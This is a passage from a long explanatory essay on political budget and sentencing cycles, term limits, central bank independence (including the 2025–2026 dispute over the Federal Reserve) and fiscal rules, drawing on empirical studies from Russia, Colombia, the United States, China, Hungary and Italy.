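Primary spending rose by about 0.49 percentage points of GDP in the year up to an election. For a country with a GDP of €500 billion, that is about €2.4 billion. Total revenue did not change significantly. The four spending items below add up to almost exactly the total increase.

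| Spending item | Average, per cent of GDP | Rise before elections, points of GDP | Rise relative to the item's usual size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay of public employees | 11.0 | 0.08 | 0.7% |
| Day-to-day purchases | 6.1 | 0.03 | 0.5% |
| Investment | 3.8 | 0.09 | 2.5% |
| Other, mainly transfers such as benefits and subsidies | 22.3 | 0.29 | 1.3% |
| All primary spending | 43.2 | 0.49 | 1.1% |

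Meta-analysts would express the result for total spending as a partial correlation of about 0.06, close to Philips's average of 0.05. A cycle that counts as small by this measure can still involve a good deal of money, because the measure depends on how much of the variation in budgets elections explain, and budgets vary a lot for other reasons.

The estimate depends heavily on the regression's adjustments. In simple annual averages, the four items together grew by only 0.14 points more in election years than in other years, less than a third of the regression's figure. The two comparisons define the election period differently, so they should not match exactly.

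Governments may still consider elections when they set taxes, despite the lack of a revenue effect. Fuest and colleagues, cited by Afonso and colleagues, studied 22 countries from 1960 to 2014 and found that governments often put off tax increases until after the vote, especially increases in income tax and value added tax. A delayed increase can be hard to see in total revenue, which also changes with wages, prices and profits.

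Afonso and colleagues found no significant rise in spending before early elections. They suggest that governments that fall unexpectedly have no time to change a budget that parliament has already passed. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They estimated a rise of 0.27 points before early elections, with a plausible range from a cut of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 0.9. That range includes the 0.65 points they found for regular elections under the same definition, so the two kinds of election may not differ.

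The estimated rise in spending varied widely between countries. It was only about 0.1 points in countries with debts above 90 per cent of GDP, compared with almost 0.6 in the others. It was nearly 1.5 points in countries that had not yet joined the Union, compared with about 0.4 in members. Brender and Drazen's explanation could account for the second gap, since most of the countries that joined after 2000 were post-communist. The Union's limits on deficits and debt could also explain it.

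### Investment and day-to-day spending

Rogoff's model predicts that before an election governments will move money from investment to services that voters can see at once. Katsimi and Sarantides (2012) found such a shift in 19 rich countries between 1972 and 1999, along with a fall in revenue from direct taxes. Cazals and Mandon's draft also found a clear shift from capital spending to current spending, such as wages and subsidies. Philips found no reliable change in either kind of spending. He found the clearest spending cycle in grants from one level of government to another, where the effect was more than twice the average.

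In the EU study, by contrast, investment rose before elections, and it rose more than any other item relative to its usual size. The rise is uncertain because it was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level and lost significance when Afonso and colleagues compared each quarter with the one before. But it was significant at the usual level over the 18 months before the vote. They suggest that governments schedule projects well ahead so that the work coincides with the campaign.

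Both findings could be right for their own time and place. The Union pays for many roads, railways and other projects in its poorer members, so a government there may be able to raise wages before an election without cutting investment. Afonso and colleagues found that investment grew faster in member countries than in those that had yet to join. They also found that investment did not rise before elections in countries with high debts, where governments are less able to fund both wages and investment.

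Some of the disagreement may also come from how researchers measure the shift. Katsimi and Sarantides measured investment as a share of total spending in some of their regressions. If investment rises from 4 to 4.05 per cent of GDP while total spending rises from 40 to 42, that share falls from 10 per cent to 9.6 even though the government is investing more. Cazals and Mandon excluded such regressions from their review for this reason.

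### Why investment in the accounts can mislead

These studies measure gross fixed capital formation, the national accounts term for spending on assets that last more than a year, such as buildings, roads and equipment. This measures long-term investment only indirectly, because an asset that lasts for decades can also please voters within weeks.

| Spending | How the accounts usually treat it | When voters benefit |
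| --- | --- | --- |
| New water mains | Investment | Mostly after the next election |
| A sports hall that opens before the vote | Investment | Before and after it |
| Routine upkeep of a flood wall | Day-to-day spending | Mostly after the next election |
| A bonus for public employees | Day-to-day spending | Before it |

Investment could rise before an election because a government builds more sports halls, without any increase in work on water mains. A fall could be harmless if it only delays the sports halls. Much of the spending that protects the future, including nursery teachers' pay and most emergency training, isn't counted as investment.

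The figure is also for gross investment, which means it doesn't subtract wear on existing assets. If a town builds a hall for €5 million while its pipes lose €8 million of their value through neglect, the accounts record €5 million of gross investment, although the town's assets are worth €3 million less than before.

The timing of spending can also mislead. One government might spend €100 million on a railway in four equal annual parts, while another spends €10 million, €20 million, €30 million and €40 million over the four years of its term. Both would invest the same amount and build the same railway, but a regression would find an election cycle only in the second government's spending.

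A more serious problem is that the regression compares election years with other years in the same country. If elections made governments neglect their water mains every year, the neglect would become part of the country effect $\mu_i$ and the regression would show no cycle. The same would happen if voters kept electing mayors like Ben. A country could therefore invest too little for decades even if its budget showed no election cycle.

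## Local governments, term limits and officials who face no election

Researchers can compare far more local elections than national ones. A single country can hold hundreds of local elections under the same constitution, courts and currency, so fewer differences between places could be mistaken for effects of elections. Some governments also keep monthly local accounts, and rules such as term limits create natural experiments.

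### Russian governors and late wages

Most Russian regions elected their own governors from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. Akhmedov and Zhuravskaya (2003), in *Opportunistic Political Cycles*, followed monthly budgets in 86 regions around 159 of these elections. They estimated how far spending departed from its usual path in each of the twelve months before and after a vote, and divided each region's figures by the national average to remove nationwide trends. The law forbade governors to move the election date. Some elections took place early or late, mostly because a governor had left for a federal job, but excluding these elections left the results almost unchanged.

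| Spending | Rise before the election | Fall afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 13% over a year | 17% |
| Education | 13% over two months | 13% |
| Health care | 11% over two months | 12% |
| Culture | 11% over two months | 19% |
| Subsidies to industry | 28% over two months | 32% |
| Mass media | 30% over six months | 35% |
| Social payments | 34% over six months | 23% |

Total spending rose mostly in the last three months before the vote, then fell in the election month and the month after. Industrial growth did not change, so governors produced a budget cycle without the boom that Nordhaus's model predicts.

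Governors also timed the payment of overdue wages, which regional governments at the time often owed their employees. A year before an election these debts stood 39 per cent above trend, and by the month before the vote they were 13 per cent below it. Akhmedov and Zhuravskaya conclude that a governor did best by letting wage debts build up during the term and paying them off shortly before the election. The voters who benefited were receiving money they were already owed. Many were poor and could not easily borrow while they waited, so the cycle did harm even though it took nothing from long-term investment. Akhmedov and Zhuravskaya also report in their final article, published in 2004, that spending shifted towards direct payments to voters.

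Annual accounts would have shown little of this. If a region normally spends 100 million roubles a month and adds 13 million in the month before an election, its spending for the year rises by only about 1 per cent. Quarterly accounts would show no change at all if the region also spent 13 million less in the month after the vote and both months fell in the same quarter. This could explain why some earlier researchers found weak cycles or none, but not why a study of Germany that also used monthly data found no opportunistic cycle.

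Pre-election spending seems to have won votes. A 10 per cent larger cycle raised the governor's votes, relative to those of the main challenger, by about 3.5 per cent. The true effect could be larger, because governors who are sure of winning have little reason to spend, which biases the estimate downward. However, the estimate excludes four elections that would have strongly affected it. Brender and Drazen found no group of countries in which deficits helped incumbents, but federal grants funded part of the cycle in Russia, so voters who dislike borrowing had less reason to object. In regions that received these grants, they rose by about 16 per cent in the month before the vote.

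The cycles were smaller in regions with freer media, more open governments and more educated voters. They also shrank by over 30 per cent with each round of elections, as they would if voters were learning. But most regions held their first election in the data under Boris Yeltsin and their second under Vladimir Putin, who watched the governors more closely. When Akhmedov and Zhuravskaya looked at each presidency separately, most of the decline disappeared, so they could not tell whether it came from voters learning or from tighter control.

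### Roads before elections in Colombia

Unlike Russian governors, who mostly paid people, Colombian mayors built things. In *Electoral Manipulation via Expenditure Composition*, Drazen and Eslava (2005) compiled the accounts of nearly 1,100 Colombian municipalities from 1987 to 2000, a period with six local elections on fixed dates. They studied municipalities in a single country because these share national laws, and because local politicians can direct spending at particular voters more easily than national politicians can.

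Investment rose by about 15 per cent before elections. Infrastructure spending rose by 45 to 65 per cent, depending on which other influences Drazen and Eslava controlled for, and spending on water, power and communications rose by about a fifth. Municipalities paid for these increases largely by cutting other spending. Current transfers, which include pensions for former employees, fell by close to 30 per cent, and interest payments fell by close to 10 per cent. Pay for temporary workers fell by at least a quarter, although pay for permanent staff rose. Total spending grew by only about 3 per cent, and in half of the calculations this increase was indistinguishable from zero.

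This is the reverse of the shift in Rogoff's model, where the mayor runs extra buses and puts off the sewers. But a road crew or a new water plant is easy to see, while few people notice a late payment to a lender. Elections favoured construction in Colombia because voters noticed it. This does not show that the mayors chose useful projects or maintained old ones.

Drazen and Eslava also explain why sensible voters might reward spending that they suspect is electioneering. Suppose that half of all mayors care about roads and half care about running a large office. Mayors of the road-building kind build every year. The others build only before an election, and only if they think they can win it. Suppose voters see an even chance that the race is winnable. Out of 100 mayors, the 50 who care about roads will build, and so will 25 of the others. A mayor who builds therefore has a two-in-three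 chance of being the kind voters want, compared with one in two before anyone saw the roads. The mathematical version is

$$p_1 = \frac{p}{p + z(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of mayors who care about roads, $z$ is the chance that the race is winnable, and $p_1$ is the chance that a mayor who builds cares about roads. If voters were certain that every race was winnable, $z$ would be 1 and the roads would tell them nothing. Voters here are trying to learn a politician's preferences, not her competence, as they would have to do to choose between Ada's water mains and Ben's streets.

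When investment's share of a municipality's budget rose by 10 per cent, the incumbent party's share of the vote rose by about 1 per cent. A large increase in the deficit, of two standard deviations, reduced the party's vote share by about 4.2 per cent. These estimates assume that mayors did not adjust their budgets in response to changes in popularity that the researchers could not see. Drazen and Eslava admit that this may be a strong assumption. The final version of the study, *Electoral manipulation via voter-friendly spending* (2010), keeps the argument that incumbents change what they spend money on rather than how much they spend.

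Some of the investment in the accounts may also have paid for vote-buying. Colombia limits direct contracting before elections, but *Contract clientelism* (2021) reports that incumbents there award low-quality infrastructure contracts during campaigns, and that the firms receiving them donate to the campaign in return. Spending on a road that begins to crumble two years later is poor evidence that a government plans for the long term.

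Evidence from Mexico shows why a rise in investment before elections does not settle whether elections are good for investment overall. Drazen and Eslava cite Gonzalez's finding that Mexican infrastructure spending also rose before elections. But Unda Gutiérrez (2022), in *Democratization and Local Finances*, found that competitive elections led the country's urban municipalities to invest too little in infrastructure and spend too much on running costs. These findings can both be true. Suppose a town with safe incumbents invests 30 pesos of every 100 each year, while a town with close elections invests 20 in most years and 24 before a vote. A researcher who compares years within the second town will find that elections raise investment, while one who compares the two towns will find that competition lowers it. Only the comparison between towns can detect neglect that continues every year,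 but its result is more likely to be distorted by other differences between them.

### Prison sentences before elections

Elections can also influence decisions that barely affect a local budget. All but four American states elect their chief local prosecutors, usually called district attorneys. These prosecutors decide whom to charge and what plea bargains to offer, and more than 95 per cent of convictions come from plea bargains. A county prosecutor who wants to look tough can seek long prison terms at little expense to the county, because the state pays for most of them, and much of that spending comes after the election.

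Okafor (2021), in *Prosecutor Politics*, compiled data on the careers of more than 4,200 district attorneys who held office between roughly 1986 and 2006. Counties elect prosecutors in different years, so Okafor could compare counties that were holding an election with counties that were not. Allowing for differences between the groups, he estimated that prison admissions per head were about 4.5 per cent higher in election years. For drug offences the figure was 7.6 per cent. A county of 500,000 people with the average admission rate would send about 840 people to prison a year, so an election would add about 38.

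Crime and arrests did not rise in election years, so the extra prisoners did not result from more crime or busier police. Removing the years in which a county also elected a mayor or sheriff made little difference. The increase in total prison time was larger in contested elections, and both measures rose more in counties that had recently voted Republican for president. The prosecutor's own politics made no clear difference. Okafor infers that prosecutors were responding more to local voters than to their own beliefs.

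A cycle in sentencing does not show which year's decisions were better. If voters want severe punishment, a prosecutor may follow their wishes in election years and neglect them the rest of the time. However, the punishment for a crime should not depend on the date, and people punished more harshly because of an election have good reason to complain.

Judges provide even better evidence about motives. *Crime, punishment, and politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2013) found that sentences for serious crimes in Washington State were about 10 per cent longer at the end of a judge's political cycle than at the beginning. North Carolina makes its judges rotate between districts, so the same judge sometimes works in districts where residents cannot vote for her. *Electoral Sentencing Cycles* reports that sentences there rose as an election approached, but only when judges faced an opponent and were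 sitting in the district that elected them. Tiredness, a crime wave or a statewide change of mood would also have affected the sentences they gave in other districts.

These findings don't apply everywhere. *Rules versus norms* (Dippel and Poyker, 2021) added seven states to the four covered by earlier studies of judges and found that the strength of the cycle varied widely. An earlier version, *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?* (2019), reports no cycle in several states, apparently because few judges there faced a serious challenger. Prosecutors often have no opponent either. Only 23 per cent of the 3,231 regular contests between 2020 and 2024 had more than one candidate (UNC School of Law, *Prosecutors and Politics Project Releases New National Study of Prosecutor Elections*, 2026). Uncontested elections put little pressure on prosecutors, so much of the United States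 may now elect them without an election cycle in sentencing.

### Term limits separate incentives from selection

Spending and sentencing cycles show the incentive effect of elections but provide little evidence on whether elections change who holds office. Term limits can help answer that question, but simply comparing governors in their first and last permitted terms gives the wrong answer. A last-term governor has different incentives because she cannot seek re-election, and in many states she has also already won re-election, which a first-term governor has not.

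American states have had different limits at different times, which fills in the missing combinations.

| | Governor can run again | Governor cannot run again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First term | States with no limit or a two-term limit | States with a one-term limit |
| Second term | States with no limit | States with a two-term limit |

Comparing governors within a row isolates the incentive effect, because they are at the same stage of their careers but differ in whether they can run again. Governors within a column face the same incentive, so comparing them shows how reelected governors differ from newcomers. That difference includes the selection effect and whatever governors learn on the job.

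James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011) made both comparisons in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*. Growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again than under those who could not. The same was true of re-elected governors compared with first-term ones. By these measures, elections improved government both by giving governors a reason to work hard and by keeping the better ones in office.

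Their method also explained why an earlier finding had seemed to disappear. In *Does Political Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), Timothy Besley and Anne Case studied governors between 1950 and 1986 and found that taxes and spending rose under Democrats who could not run again, and that state incomes fell. When researchers added later years, the effect of term limits seemed to vanish. Many states had by then replaced one-term limits with two-term limits, so more of the governors in their last term had already been re-elected. If losing the chance of re-election lowers growth by half a percentage point, and re-elected governors deliver half a point more than newcomers, growth in a state with a two-term limit will be the same in both terms. A researcher who compares the two terms will wrongly conclude that elections have no effect.

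These results favor elections, but they don't show whether elections encourage long-term investment. A governor can lower taxes and spending by skipping bridge repairs, and growth during a term does not show what the next governor will inherit. Lower borrowing costs are more reassuring, because people who buy long-term bonds care about the state's finances many years ahead. But they want to know whether the state will repay its debts, which it can do even if its water pipes are in very bad condition.

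They also do not show whether voters favour politicians like Ben. Alt and his colleagues found that re-elected governors performed better, which suggests that elections select for competence. Elections could also favour short-term politicians. To find out, researchers would need to compare how re-elected and first-term governors treat maintenance or disaster preparedness when neither group can run again. A small advantage at each election could slowly fill offices with short-term politicians, but this is a calculation that nobody has confirmed with data like these.

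Term limits also remove less of the electoral incentive than they seem to. Colombia's mayors produced a large budget cycle even though the law barred them from immediate re-election. Drazen and Eslava point out that mayors wanted their party to win and often ran for another office later. City council members could seek re-election, so they also had reason to want new roads. Comparing officials who can run again with those who cannot is therefore likely to understate how much elections influence behaviour.

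### Longer terms in Argentina

A longer term leaves re-election possible but puts it further away. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi (2011), in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, used a lottery in Argentina's Congress to study the effect of term length. When democracy returned in 1983, voters elected the whole lower house at once. The constitution called for half the seats to come up for election every two years, so the house drew lots to decide which new members would serve two years and which would serve four. Because the lottery came after the election, the two groups should have contained the same kinds of politician, so any difference between them reflects incentives rather than selection by voters.

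Members with four-year terms worked harder, by measures such as attendance and bills introduced, than colleagues who would have to leave or face the voters in two years. A similar lottery in the Senate in 2001 supported the result. Older theories of electoral discipline had predicted the opposite, on the grounds that a politician who must soon face the voters has less room to be lazy. Okafor notes that Dal Bó and Rossi's own model also allows for harder work under short terms in some conditions.

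Dal Bó and Rossi explain the result as a matter of investment. A bill takes time to draft and pass, and a member who will still be in Congress to benefit from it has more reason to begin. Suppose a bill takes a year of work and then brings its sponsor some credit in every remaining year of the term. A member with a two-year term gets one year of credit, while a member with a four-year term gets three. Their result is the most direct evidence among the local and legislative studies that a longer horizon makes politicians more willing to invest. But these politicians were investing their own effort in work that would help them within four years. Dal Bó and Rossi did not measure whether members with longer terms passed laws that left anyone better off twenty years later.

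### Officials who answer to a superior

Officials who never face voters may avoid the electoral pressure for short-term, visible results, but they may still try to please whoever decides their future. Virginia's legislature chooses the state's judges, and Facing South's *How judicial elections contribute to mass incarceration* (2019) reports that Virginia was the only state Dippel and Poyker studied where judges became less likely to give harsher sentences as their terms ended. One suggested reason is that legislators have to find the money for prisons. If so, Virginia's judges were trying to please legislators, who wanted something different from what voters wanted.

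Russia's governors went through a similar change in the mid-2000s, when Putin replaced their elections with appointment. Elections returned in 2012 under tight control. Governors then depended on the Kremlin, which wanted the ruling party to do well in national elections. Sidorkin and Vorobyev, in *Political Cycles and Electoral Fraud in Russian Regions*, argue that delivering those results was crucial to a governor's chance of reappointment. They found that the ruling party won by larger margins in a region when the governor's term was nearly over. Turovsky and Sukhova (2024), in *Political Business Cycles in Russia*, found that regional spending now depends on the cycle of federal elections. A governor who doesn't need local votes to keep his job can still have a strong interest in what happens just before an election.

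China offers a harder test because its provincial leaders and mayors face no competitive elections. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, studied provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. Leaders whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Their superiors seemed to give more weight to average growth over a leader's whole tenure than to growth in the latest year. American voters give more weight to the latest year when they judge presidents, perhaps because, unlike party officials, they don't have the complete record in front of them. This explanation would fit the experiments in which people stopped favouring the last year once they saw the total.

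Even when superiors can see the total, officials have little reason to do work that it leaves out. In *Incentives and Outcomes*, Jing Wu and colleagues (2013) compared the careers of city leaders. Leaders who spent more on transport had better chances of promotion, while spending on the environment brought no such advantage. Roads and railways raise growth and land prices soon enough for a superior to notice. The benefits of cleaner water come slowly, and growth figures often don't record them. These leaders face the same choice as Ada does between streets and water mains, but they are judged by a party committee instead of voters.

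Other researchers doubt that China rewards growth as consistently as this account requires. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012), in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*, found no evidence that growth earned officials a higher rank in the party's Central Committee. Ties to top leaders, education and tax collection mattered more. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim (2015), in *Political Selection in China*, found that strong growth mainly helped leaders who already had connections at the top. The disagreement may partly reflect the level of office, since the Central Committee is far above a city government and top leaders have more reason to care about loyalty at that level.

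The growth figures are also suspect. Jeremy Wallace (2016), in *Juking the Stats?*, compared them with electricity use, which is harder to fake. He found that reported growth ran further ahead of electricity use in years when a province changed leaders. Some officials who seemed to win promotion through growth may therefore have exaggerated it. That would weaken the claim that China promotes its most capable economic managers, but strengthen the claim that measuring officials changes what they do, since they would have little reason to inflate figures that didn't affect their careers.

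### Democracy and income over decades

Unelected governments can be short-sighted too, so elected governments should be judged against how unelected ones actually perform. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2019) attempted this comparison in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic after a slump, so some of the growth that follows could be ordinary recovery. To address this, they controlled for the path of income before the change. They also compared countries using regional waves of democratisation, when a country's neighbours were becoming democratic as well.

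"Democracy Does Cause Growth" (Acemoglu et al., 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 per cent after roughly 25 years, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The gain seems to come from more investment in capital, schooling and health. Schooling costs money now and pays off several elections later, so democracies appear to do more of the kind of spending that elections supposedly discourage.

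This finding counts heavily against the idea that replacing elections with appointment would make governments more far-sighted, but it doesn't show that elections have no short-term bias. Democracy also brings a freer press, more independent courts and limits on what rulers can seize, and these could encourage enough investment to outweigh some neglect before elections. A democracy could invest more than a dictatorship and still invest less than it would with longer terms or better public accounts. Twenty-five years is also too short to show whether a country is creating problems that will take a century to appear.

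Elections most clearly affect when officials act and whom they try to please. Russian officials paid wages just before the vote because that was when the payments could win votes, and judges in North Carolina were harsher only where the people watching them could remove them. But officials can prefer visible results even without elections. If Ada's province abolished elections and promoted the mayors whose towns grew fastest, she would no longer have to finish the streets by October, but she would still have little reason to replace the water mains. She would also have less to fear from neglecting them, because residents with brown water could no longer vote her out.

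## Rules, independent agencies and spending bans

Abolishing elections would not make governments far-sighted, so most reformers have kept elections and taken particular tools away from the government, either permanently or for the months before a vote. In Nordhaus's model, an incumbent needs voters who reward a late boom and enough control over the economy to produce one. These reforms try to reduce that control rather than change the voters.

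| Device | What the government loses | What it can still try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central bank independence | Control of interest rates | Appointing allies, dismissing critics, private pressure |
| Fiscal rule | Freedom to borrow or spend above a limit | Optimistic forecasts, tax cuts, spending through companies it owns |
| Fiscal council | The last word on what its policies will cost | Ignoring the council |
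| Spending ban | One kind of spending for a few months | Spending earlier or by another procedure |

All four deal mainly with timing and borrowing. A town could obey every one of them and still never replace its water mains.

### Central bank independence and inflation

An independent central bank sets interest rates without taking orders from the government. Its governors usually serve long fixed terms, and politicians can dismiss them only for a serious reason. A president who cannot cut interest rates in February has one less way to reduce unemployment before a November election. The unions in Alesina's model also have more reason to believe a promise of low inflation if it comes from a central banker who gains nothing from an electoral boom.

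Most of the evidence comes from comparing countries. Researchers score central banks on features such as who appoints the governor and whether the bank must lend to the government, then compare the scores with inflation. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers did this for 16 rich countries in 1993. They found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, and no sign of slower growth. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks, and their inflation averaged about 3 per cent between 1955 and 1988. In Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent, it averaged about 8 per cent.

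Economists still argue about whether independence caused the difference. Many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and voters who hate inflation may support an independent central bank and also elect governments that would have kept prices stable anyway. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that financial firms, which tend to lose from inflation, lobby for both independence and low inflation. If he is right, a country that copied Germany's law without a similar lobby would gain little. A sample of sixteen countries is too small to separate these explanations.

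Studies of election timing are more useful here because they compare the same country at different times. Sami Alpanda and Adam Honig reported in 2009 that monetary policy loosened before elections in developing countries whose central banks lacked independence. They found little sign of this in rich countries, so there was less loosening for independence to prevent.

### What happens when presidents press the Federal Reserve

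The governor of a legally independent central bank may still take the president's calls. To measure how much such contact matters, Drechsel, in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, used presidents' daily schedules to collect records of personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. The schedules account for the presidents' time almost minute by minute. He found more than 800 contacts, according to the University of Maryland. Nixon had 160 in about five years, while Bill Clinton had six in eight years.

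The number of contacts alone does not measure pressure, since a president may call the Fed because a large bank is failing. Drechsel therefore used the Nixon years, for which historians know what the president wanted. He put the contacts into a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each economic series from the recent past of all of them. The part they fail to predict is called a "shock", and many causes could produce the same shock. Drechsel narrowed down the causes by requiring his estimates to agree with what is known about Nixon's pressure on Burns. He then looked for similar shocks in other years and found them mostly in the 1970s and under Lyndon Johnson in the 1960s, EconoFact reports.

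Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied to the Federal Reserve, kept up for six months, raises the price level by more than 8 per cent. The estimated effect on economic activity was slightly negative and statistically weak.

Presidential pressure on the Fed also raised expected inflation more than ordinary monetary loosening did. That fits the rational-expectations argument, since firms and unions that see this pressure can raise prices and wages early.

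The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size, because the result depends so heavily on Nixon. In August 1971, he also froze wages and prices and ended the dollar's link to gold. Drechsel allowed for fiscal policy, technological progress and events abroad, but it is hard to separate the effects of Nixon's pressure on Burns from those of his other economic policies at the time.

### The dispute over the Fed since 2025

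Twelve officials vote on American interest rates. Seven are governors, whom the president nominates, and five are heads of the regional Federal Reserve banks. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so one seat normally comes up every two years, and a president who waits for terms to end can fill two of the 12 votes in four years. The law lets a president remove governors only "for cause". Without that limit, a president could try to replace all seven, who hold a majority of the votes.

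Donald Trump has tested that protection since returning to office. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let him dismiss members of two other independent agencies while their lawsuits continued, but it set the Fed apart as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", according to Today Headline's *Supreme Court gives Trump unprecedented power to fire regulators*. That August he became the first president to try to remove a Fed governor when he moved to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Biden appointee, over alleged false statements in mortgage applications. Cook denies the allegations and calls them a pretext for removing her over interest rates.

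On 29 June 2026, the Court overturned a 1935 precedent and allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of independent agencies without giving a reason. In a separate ruling that day, it voted 5–4 to let Cook keep her job while her lawsuit continues. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that removing her immediately would turn her protection into "little more than at-will employment", as quoted in WTOP News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026).

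The Cook ruling protects the Fed less than it might seem to. Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026) reports that the Court objected to the procedure, because Trump had not given Cook a proper chance to answer the charges. The Court did not decide whether the charges were true.

Trump then tried again to fire Cook, this time by way of a hearing. ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026) reported in August that the White House had restarted the effort. In October he created a committee to question her on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). The White House later moved the hearing to 14 December. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) lists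 Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, as one of the committee's three members. Cook's lawyer says she will not take part unless the arrangements change, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*. If the courts accept such a hearing as sufficient, the June ruling will only have delayed her dismissal.

Trump also used the ordinary power of appointment to replace Jerome Powell as chairman with Kevin Warsh in May 2026. Powell stayed on the board as a governor, which denied Trump a vacancy. In *Who really controls the Fed board?*, Williams (2026) warned that Powell's presence and unclear rules about who runs the board could together lead to a struggle for control.

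The new chairman has not delivered the low interest rates Trump wanted. The committee left rates unchanged at Warsh's first meeting in June and raised them in September, weeks before the midterms. In October it held them at 3.75 to 4 per cent. Cook and one other member voted for another rise, according to the German investor article *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026). Trump has called for rates of 1 per cent or lower, according to NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026). He said Warsh should have voted against the September rise. In early December investors expected another rise, with inflation well above the Fed's 2 per cent target.

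This is close to the opposite of 1972, when Burns eased policy before the election. It suggests that independence can hold even under a chairman the president chose, although nobody can tell whether rates would have risen sooner without the pressure. Outsiders also don't see all of the pressure. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reports that Trump and Warsh have spoken several times since May, and that the calls Trump revealed are missing from the calendars Warsh publishes.

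### Hungary's central bank

Hungary's government gained influence over its central bank. In 2013 Viktor Orbán made his economy minister, György Matolcsy, the bank's governor. The Irish Times says the government steadily reduced the bank's independence and blames this for persistently higher inflation before the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hungarian prices are now about 23 per cent higher than if they had followed the European Union average since 2020.

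The central bank probably accounts for only part of that gap. Hungary depended heavily on imported energy, and Orbán increased spending before the 2022 election. In the Czech Republic, whose central bank kept its independence, inflation also peaked at about 18 per cent in 2022, though Hungary's passed 25 per cent. Hungary's inflation before 2020 is better evidence against the bank, because neither the pandemic nor the war can explain it. Orbán lost the 2026 election despite any benefit he got from a friendlier central bank.

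### Fiscal rules in 77 democracies

A fiscal rule, which is a standing legal limit on deficits, debt or spending, is supposed to stop a government from borrowing to pay for larger pensions just before an election. An independent central bank cannot stop this borrowing.

Gootjes, de Haan and Jong-A-Pin (2021) tested whether such rules weaken election cycles, using data on 77 democracies from 1984 to 2015. They scored each country's rules from 0 to 5, with up to one point each for coverage, legal standing, supporting procedures, enforcement and flexibility. They then estimated the change in the budget balance around an election as

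$$\text{election effect} = \beta + \theta R$$

where $R$ is the strength of the rules, $\beta$ is the effect in a country with none, and $\theta$ is the difference that each extra point makes. The balance worsened around elections in countries with weak rules. Above a score of about 2.5, the researchers could no longer detect an effect.

They took this as evidence that strong rules restrain election cycles, but it is weaker than it looks, because in their main estimates $\theta$ was not itself statistically significant. Suppose an election worsens the balance by 0.6 points of GDP without rules, with a margin of error of 0.4, and by 0.2 points with strong rules, with a margin of 0.5. Only the effect without rules is clearly different from zero. But the two ranges overlap so much that the rules may have made no difference. (The figures are illustrative.)

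Rules did not appear to restrain cycles before the 2008 financial crisis or in new democracies. The second exception matters because Brender and Drazen found that cycles are largest in new democracies. Countries that dislike deficits are also more likely to adopt rules. Gootjes and colleagues tried to correct for this and got similar results, but they cite a review of earlier research which found that failing to correct for it makes rules look considerably more effective than they are.

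It's also unclear why a government would obey a rule when it has an election to win. *Fiscal rules and fiscal outcomes in EMU* argues that rules restrain governments only if breaking them has serious enough consequences. It finds that governments in the euro area largely enforce their national rules on themselves, yet stricter rules are associated with better budgets. The paper suggests that a government can suffer politically at home for breaking a rule, even without an outside enforcer.

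### Italian towns above and below 5,000 people

Italy provides a better test because a national rule applied to some towns and not others. From 2001 to 2012 its Domestic Stability Pact, which limited municipal budgets, exempted towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. Bonfatti and Forni (2019), in *Fiscal rules to tame the political budget cycle*, studied the years from 2005, when the pact began to cover investment. They left out towns with more than 15,000 people, which elect their mayors under a different system. Italian towns vote in different years, so the researchers could separate the effect of an election from that of a national boom or slump.

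One estimate is that investment rose by about 11 per cent in the election year and the two years before it, and that the rule reduced this rise by about 80 per cent. A separate estimate at the 5,000 cutoff is that investment rose by 18 per cent in exempt towns and by about three-quarters less in towns under the rule.

Researchers need to compare towns of similar size on either side of the cutoff to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of size. Average investment rose before elections by about €31 per person in the exempt towns and by €13 in the larger ones. But larger towns invest about 60 per cent less per person in any year, so the two increases are nearly the same in proportion to usual spending.

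Italian mayors also earn more once their town passes the cutoff of 5,000 inhabitants, and better-paid mayors might behave differently. But an earlier study by Grembi and colleagues found that deficits grew in small towns after the government relaxed the rule for them in 2001. The difference in pay existed both before and after that change, so it cannot easily explain the larger deficits.

The size of the effect is less certain. In an earlier version that covered 2004 to 2006, Forni and Bonfatti estimated the pre-election rise at 35 per cent and the reduction at two-thirds. In both versions, they found that the rule removed most of the cycle.

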